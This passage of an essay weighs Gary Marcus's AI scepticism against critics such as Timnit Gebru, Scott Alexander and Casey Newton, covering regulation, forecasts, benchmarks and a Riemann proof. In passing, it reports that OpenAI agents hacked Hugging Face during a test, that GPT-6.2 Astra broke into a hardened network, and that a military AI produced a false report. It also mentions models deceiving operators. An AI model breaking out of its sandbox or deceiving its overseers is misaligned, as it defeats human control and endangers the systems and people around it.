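The simplest version of the distraction argument is that attention is limited, so time spent on rogue machines is taken from issues like copyright or data centres. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. Musk replied that climate change wouldn't kill every human, but AI could. If only extinction counts, even an enormous catastrophe becomes a lower priority.

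Bender and Gebru also argue that talk of AI doom works as advertising. Bender has written that software which could take over the world "must be something amazing". Gebru thinks customers believe this and then trust the software with serious work. Her interviewer at The Paper described a US military AI system that mistook an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. The Americans were preparing to board when an officer noticed that an AI had written the report and got it wrong. Gebru blamed the "machine god" story for persuading people to use such systems.

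Talk of doom can also give a company an excuse, because if a model "went rogue", the company looks unlucky instead of negligent. Moskovitz (2026) quotes Gebru's question to WIRED, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" She said that when a bridge falls down, people ask who built it so badly.

Marcus accepts much of this when it comes to extinction. Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* reports his view that society should attend to real dangers instead of far-fetched scenarios in which no one survives. By September 2026 he was accusing doomers of having "aided and abetted" a dangerous concentration of power, a charge close to Gebru's. But he thinks catastrophes short of extinction are part of the case for regulation. In one of his scenarios, someone uses AI to manipulate the markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute escalates into nuclear war.

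Gebru's ship scenario is nearly the same. She said that if such a mistake led to a war between two countries, everybody's life would be in danger. So she also takes seriously a future catastrophe caused by unreliable AI, which is what Marcus meant by mediocre AI risk. She and Marcus disagree mainly about dangers from things AI does well, such as breaking into networks. Gebru tends to treat talk of powerful AI as marketing, and the Astra results suggest this is a mistake.

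The White House agreement is her best evidence that talk of disaster does political damage. Executives spent weeks warning of it, and the result was a set of voluntary standards. That fits her prediction of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. But an administration this friendly to the industry might have chosen voluntary standards anyway, and Marcus used the same warnings to argue for a boycott and a deal with China.

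### An inspection before release

Gebru's bridge example suggests a way to test the distraction claim, since builders need permits. Suppose a law required every AI company to pass an independent inspection before releasing a model. Gebru and Marcus would probably both support something like it, since she favours leaving enough time for thorough testing and he has pointed to medicine, aviation and cars as precedents.

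On Gebru's view, the inspectors would check for bias, invented facts and dangerous advice to children, and might also require documentation. The Markup reports that her paper "Datasheets for Datasets" drew on her work as a circuit designer, where components come with a sheet describing how to use them. With similar documentation for a chatbot, an inspector could refuse to approve it for military intelligence. Marcus would want many of the same checks, but he would also have reason to ask whether a criminal could use the model to attack a power grid, and whether its safeguards would hold against someone who kept trying to get around them.

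Inspectors who cared only about extinction could approve a racist chatbot that makes things up, as long as it couldn't design a pathogen or deceive its operators. Their focus on extinction would then be a real distraction from those harms. But adding Marcus's checks to Gebru's requires only money and inspectors' time, and some checks address both sets of concerns. Testing whether a model invents intelligence reports, for example, helps protect merchant sailors and prevent wars.

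On either view, inspecting a finished model misses some harms. A company takes artists' work and underpays the people who label its data before there is a model to inspect, and a data centre uses the same amount of water whether or not the model is accurate. These problems need copyright, labour and environmental law. Here Gebru has a point against Marcus too, because a debate about how reliably models behave can leave out these harms as easily as a debate about extinction can.

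Another problem is that an inspection before release would have come too late, because OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test. Gebru wants experienced cybersecurity specialists to examine the companies' own security, and Marcus wants rules on sandboxes. Either could have helped, and people can support both without believing in superintelligence. But how strong a sandbox needs to be depends on what the model inside it can do, and a regulator who dismisses reports of dangerous abilities as hype will probably allow one that is too weak.

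### Working with people who expect superintelligence

Marcus likes unusual alliances. He thought the real news about the pause letter was that people who were "not natural allies" had signed it, such as himself and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks whom he had debated heatedly in 2019. He found points of agreement with Yudkowsky in July 2023, and his call for a boycott relied on an admission by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger.

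Gebru wouldn't have used that admission. She told The Paper that she gives no credit to anything people from these companies say, and that researchers with a real claim should publish their data and code for others to check. People usually believe an admission because it hurts the person making it. Gebru doesn't think this one does, since a company that worries about controlling its superintelligence also hints that it will soon have one. Her objection weakens Hubinger's forecast more than his statement that Anthropic has no plan, which is the part Marcus needs.

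Gebru is similarly suspicious of outside evaluators. She doesn't regard METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities, as independent of Anthropic. She says the two share funders, naming Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic, and that their staff move in the same social circles. This is a good reason to want other auditors as well, but it doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong.

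Marcus's alliances also made his views somewhat less clear. A reader commented under his defence of the letter that his position had been lost through his association with people who tell stories about AGI. The letter he signed did discuss nonhuman minds replacing humanity.

### Is AGI worth building?

Marcus thinks the industry is going about AGI the wrong way, while Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres reject the goal itself in "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024). Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* explains that the acronym stands for seven overlapping ideologies that they think drive the race. These ideologies include transhumanism, which aims to enhance humans through technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who might live in the far future. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru says her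 main interest was the influence of eugenics on the movement.

Their other argument is that engineers can test a system with a defined job, but nobody can properly test whether AGI is safe, because it has no agreed definition and no fixed set of uses. Gebru wants small organisations around the world to build small models for particular tasks. She dislikes the phrase "slowing down AI" because it assumes that AI can develop in only one direction. She and Bender argue that "AI" has been a marketing term since 1956. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the term covers chess programs, translation software and systems that predict protein shapes, which have little in common.

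Marcus, by contrast, wants general AI that is "like stainless steel", stronger and more reliable than any of the approaches that go into it (quoted in Hendrix, *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*). He told AFP in 2023 that AI not yet invented could help with science, medicine and elder care, according to TerraDaily. Someone can share these hopes without accepting any of the seven ideologies, and a goal can be worthwhile even if some of its supporters have bad reasons for it. But achieving these hopes may not require AGI either. A system that predicts protein shapes helps medicine without being general, and Marcus would need to explain why a collection of such tools isn't enough.

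The testing argument is harder for him, because he cares most about reliability. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, that rules out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95% level, but only for tasks like the ones in the tests. People will ask a general system to do things that no tester thought of. The explicit rules Marcus favours would help, since engineers can inspect a rule and sometimes prove what it will do, but his hybrid design would still contain neural networks.

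He could reply that nobody tests doctors on every possible case either. Societies rely on licences, supervision and malpractice suits, and they could do the same with AGI. But a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients, while a company can expose millions of people to the same flaw on the day it releases a model.

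## Criticism from industry, accelerationists and AI-risk writers

Bender and Gebru agree with Marcus that LLMs are much worse than the industry pretends. His other critics mostly think he underrates them. Industry figures complain that he belittles a technology that works. Accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, oppose the kind of rules he asks for. Writers on AI risk complain that his doubts about what AI can do make people feel safer than they are.

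### The business case

Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. The leading companies were all training similar models on similar data, so he expected none of them, including OpenAI, to keep a technical lead. Prices would fall and profits would be hard to find. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) wrote on 13 November that this had happened. Training keeps getting more expensive (the Claude 5.5 models reportedly cost $10 billion to develop), while unreliable products give customers poor returns. Some firms that made extravagant claims about AI have had to rehire people.

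He thought the bubble was bursting. Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months, and he said that Anthropic, which had hoped for a $2 trillion valuation when it went public, would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. He admitted that inflated valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. But a $1.5 trillion valuation does not suggest a dud, and a week later Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentioned Anthropic's "blockbuster IPO".

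At a conference in Dubai in December, Marcus compared the AI industry to airlines because of its thin margins and said about 90% of companies investing in AI get no return, according to Anadolu Agency's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. The comparison is good, but he could be right about the economics and wrong about what the technology can do. Airlines have lost investors a lot of money and still changed how people live. A price war hurts shareholders and makes AI cheaper for everyone else, including the criminals Marcus worries about.

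### Ridicule and replies

Much of the ridicule goes back to a March 2022 essay in which Marcus suggested that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might be approaching a wall. In *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, Marcus lists his claims, including that scale isn't everything, that hallucinations (confident falsehoods) and unreliability would persist, and that LLMs wouldn't lead to AGI without a new paradigm.

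Sam Altman responded, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, joked that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. Marcus quotes both in Fortune (2025) and names Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, among others who publicly mocked him. Marcus's favourite meme, made by the AI researcher Joscha Bach, showed a stomping robot, and Elon Musk reposted it to millions. In *26 months of ridicule and failure*, Marcus replied that reliability was still unsolved.

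Altman argued his case against Marcus in June 2025, shortly after publishing an essay claiming that humanity was close to building superintelligence. Marcus had compared him to Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos deceived its investors. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*, quotes Altman's reply: "Can't tell if he is a troll or just extremely intellectually dishonest." Altman said OpenAI had hundreds of millions of happy users and the fifth-biggest website in the world. Marcus answered that he would be praising OpenAI if Altman hadn't massively overstated what the technology could do.

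Altman was right to object to the comparison with Theranos, because hundreds of millions of people wouldn't keep using ChatGPT if it did nothing for them. But its popularity isn't evidence that superintelligence is close, and Marcus was attacking promises of that sort.

Boosters' forecasts have often been bad. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet both times and got no answer. The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* reports Marcus's recollection that in 2023 Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's founder, offered to bet any amount that hallucinations would disappear within three months, but declined when Marcus proposed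 $100,000.

LeCun is an unusual critic because he came to share many of Marcus's doubts. In 2019 he told Marcus that Marcus was fighting a rear-guard battle against language models and had already lost. Marcus (2024) complains in *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* that LeCun later said LLMs "suck" without acknowledging the change. The two still disagree about how much harm LLMs will do. In late 2022 LeCun argued that LLMs had been available for four years and nobody could point to a victim.

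The most substantial criticism of Marcus's book came from Michael Rosen, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute. In *‘Taming Silicon Valley’*, published in the Washington Free Beacon, Rosen accuses him of "one-sided and unsupported assertions" and attributes most of AI's faults to the people who program it. For example, when Google's Gemini drew black American founding fathers, Marcus blamed the difficulty of making reliable guardrails. Rosen replies that Google had guardrails but chose bad ones, then fixed them.

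Both explanations seem partly right. Google chose to encourage diverse images, but presumably nobody wanted historical nonsense, and a system that understood the purpose of the instruction wouldn't have produced it. Rosen makes a stronger case about disinformation. He says the book offers little evidence that AI fakes do more damage than distortions made by people. He also prefers enforceable industry standards to government mandates, partly because he thinks the biggest companies want regulation that keeps out smaller rivals. That's a real risk, but large companies can dominate an industry association too.

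Marcus is equally critical of accelerationists in the book. He calls effective accelerationism (e/acc), their online movement, an intellectual failure because its members don't address what happens when powerful technology gets into the wrong hands. He also warns that a disaster caused by a rushed product could set AI back by a decade, delaying the progress accelerationists want.

Marcus leaves out the accelerationists' best argument, which is that delay also harms people. If AI would find a life-saving drug a year sooner, a rule that holds it up for a year means that patients who couldn't wait will die. In Dubai, Marcus proposed a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the FDA's critics have long made the same complaint about drugs. He can reply that LLMs aren't the kind of AI that will find the drug, but then his case for caution depends on his view of what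 LLMs can do.

### The exchange with Scott Alexander

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who writes about AI risk, challenged that view in 2022. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had been publishing lists of simple questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. In one question, a lawyer finds a stain on his suit trousers just before court, and GPT-3 suggested he wear his bathing suit.

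Alexander thought these lists were part of a cycle. A company releases an impressive model, and somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks and says these require true intelligence. A bigger model then does the tasks, and the critics find harder ones. Alexander retried six questions that GPT-3 had failed, and a newer version got four clearly right.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the models had improved but saw "zero qualitative change". He thought they still had no model of how the world works, so correcting some of their failures didn't fix the underlying fault. OpenAI might have added his published questions to the training data. He and Davis had worked with few examples because Brockman had promised them access to GPT-3 in 2020 but never followed up.

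Davis found a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander retested only the questions that GPT-3 had failed, so he could see improvements but not new mistakes. A model that randomly got each question right half the time would answer at least four of six old failures correctly about 34% of the time, without having improved at all. Alexander's four out of six was therefore weak evidence, although later models did far too well on the old questions for luck to explain.

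Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. He argued that each model made fewer such mistakes than the last, and that Marcus hadn't identified any kind of reasoning problem that larger models would never solve. Alexander gave some of the questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%. He reasoned that five-year-olds aren't missing a part of the brain that adults have, so perhaps models of the world develop gradually out of pattern matching. He put the chance that this was right at close to 50-50, and said he was mainly puzzled that Marcus seemed to have ruled it out.

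Marcus's distinction between an example and an underlying fault is sound, but it needs a test, most obviously writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the failure rate falls. If it does, the developers have fixed more than the published examples. Marcus partly conceded in advance that it would fall, saying that it might take three paragraphs instead of one to trip up GPT-4. But if one failure always counts as proof of a missing world model, no amount of improvement could prove him wrong, because even people make silly mistakes.

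Alexander also argued that the underlying fault might not matter. He imagined alien archaeologists studying an AI that had killed everyone, and concluding that it had only matched patterns from the lives of Caesar and Alexander the Great. Within a year, Marcus made a similar point in his essay on mediocre AI.

In February 2025, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, updated the tally of failures identified by Marcus that later models had overcome. In January 2020 Marcus had published a list of tasks that GPT-2 failed, and two years later GPT-3 could do most of them. He then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 couldn't solve, and GPT-4 solved most of those a year later. When Marcus asked ChatGPT for a table of US states in early 2025, it left some out. He had used the free version, which ran a model from May 2024. Todd gave the same requests to o1, a newer model available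 for $20 a month, which listed all 50 states and made none of the mistakes Marcus had found.

Marcus used results from the free version to argue that belief in imminent AGI was a "madness of crowds", but for that argument he needed to test the best model he could get. Testing the free version is fair if the question is what the public gets, since many people never pay for a better one.

### "Fake" or "dangerous"

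In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton took this complaint further, arguing that AI scepticism gave false comfort. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* divides AI's critics into those who think it is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". Newton put himself in the second camp and associated Marcus with the first. He thought sceptics were "staring at the floor" of AI's abilities while developers extended the upper limit. He cited as a sign of danger a report from Amazon's security chief that attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million to 750 million a day within six or seven months. Those figures count all attempts, so they don't show how many AI caused.

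Marcus called this a false dichotomy in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He had never thought a technology must be impressive to be dangerous, and he said even a 5% chance that he was wrong about LLMs was reason to start preparing at once.

Marcus is clearly right about what he believes. Newton conceded that Marcus doesn't exactly say AI is fake, and Marcus's doubts are consistent with his fears. Newton's two camps also don't cover every view. Willison (2024) describes a reply by the educator Benjamin Riley, who proposed at least nine groups of sceptics. Karpf argued in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that AI is real but the hype is manufactured, which fits neither of Newton's labels.

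Newton's better point was that somebody who hears that generative AI "will soon flame out", as Marcus had put it, may reasonably decide that it isn't worth regulating. Marcus replied that sceptics aren't known for comforting people. But in his book, published three months earlier, he had mocked the idea that AI was about to kill everyone, writing "Really, I assure you, it's not." That is reassurance, even if he was right about the near term. It does no harm to readers who also take in his warnings.

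### The results of late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude and published it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two days later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave several reasons not to generalise from it. A brilliant mathematician had guided the work for months. The solution also relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and few other fields have anything similar. He compared it to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and was of little use for anything else.

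Humans did guide Claude, but Marcus gives it too little credit. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Lean can check an argument, but a person or an AI still has to come up with it. Deep Blue is a poor comparison because it could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and breaks into networks.

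Marcus's point about checking is stronger. He predicted in 2024 that methods relying on automatic verification would help mathematics more than other fields. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, drew a more alarming conclusion from the same fact. He expects the methods to work for anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Success at hacking can also be definitely tested, so Marcus's explanation of why AI did so well at mathematics is also a reason to expect it to do well at hacking, which is one of his fears.

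The same day, METR published measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the task length at which models succeed half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, though the exact lengths were much less certain.

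A 50% success rate is still a low standard. A model with an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each of five tasks will complete all five about 3% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's trend with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. Models also did badly on tasks where success was hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

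The Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, has produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with Marcus's view of the products. Judges count a project as a success when the work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Marcus had told AFP in May 2025 that white-collar jobs were safe because in so many of them "getting the right answer actually matters". An agent that fails on 59% of projects can't replace a professional without supervision, but it could already take over a good part of the job if a client checked its work.

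### Which forecasts held

Some of Marcus's forecasts have failed. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he concedes that models beat Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve, sooner than he had imagined. In 2023 he thought generative AI might come to a "fairly swift end", but it hadn't three years later. In December 2024 he listed mathematical reasoning among the weaknesses that nobody had "remotely robustly solved", which is no longer credible for mathematics after the Riemann proof.

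Marcus was right that hallucinations would persist despite the industry's promises to remove them, and that OpenAI wouldn't keep its early lead. He was also right to doubt that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In 2022 he warned of deaths linked to chatbots, such as suicides, and says they began the following year.

His best-known claims are harder to score. In 2024 he said that by "diminishing returns" he meant gains smaller than those of 2020 to 2022, and METR's trend shows little sign of a slowdown. But Marcus says his 2022 essay was about whether scaling LLMs alone would produce AGI, and he counts Claude Code as neurosymbolic because it uses tools such as a code interpreter. By that standard almost no leading product is a pure LLM any more, so the claim may be true but no longer helps predict what AI companies will build. His 2024 forecast that GPT-5 would be late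 or disappointing is also hard to score, because he didn't say whose expectations it had to meet.

Marcus has done more than most of his critics to make his predictions testable. In 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus's *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* challenged Musk with a list of things AI wouldn't be able to do in 2029. According to The Next Web (2022), Marcus would lose if AI managed at least three. He made a similar bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases and writing a Pulitzer-quality book with little or no human help. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000, so Brundage needs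 to be about 91% confident of winning for the bet to be worth taking.

In September 2026 Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero". That was his own judgement, not the panel's, and at least one task now looks solvable. It requires AI to translate the proofs in 20 out of 20 published papers into a form that a computer can check. The Riemann proof makes success much more plausible but doesn't settle the question, because Claude was formalising its own work with Alpöge rather than other people's papers.

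Brundage could still easily lose the bet, because four of the ten tasks require the standard of the most accomplished humans. AI could do the other six and still fall two short. Marcus's latest forecast, which in Dubai he called his number one prediction, is that AGI won't arrive in 2027. He may well be right, but AI doesn't have to be able to write a Pulitzer-quality book to be dangerous, and GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into a hardened network.
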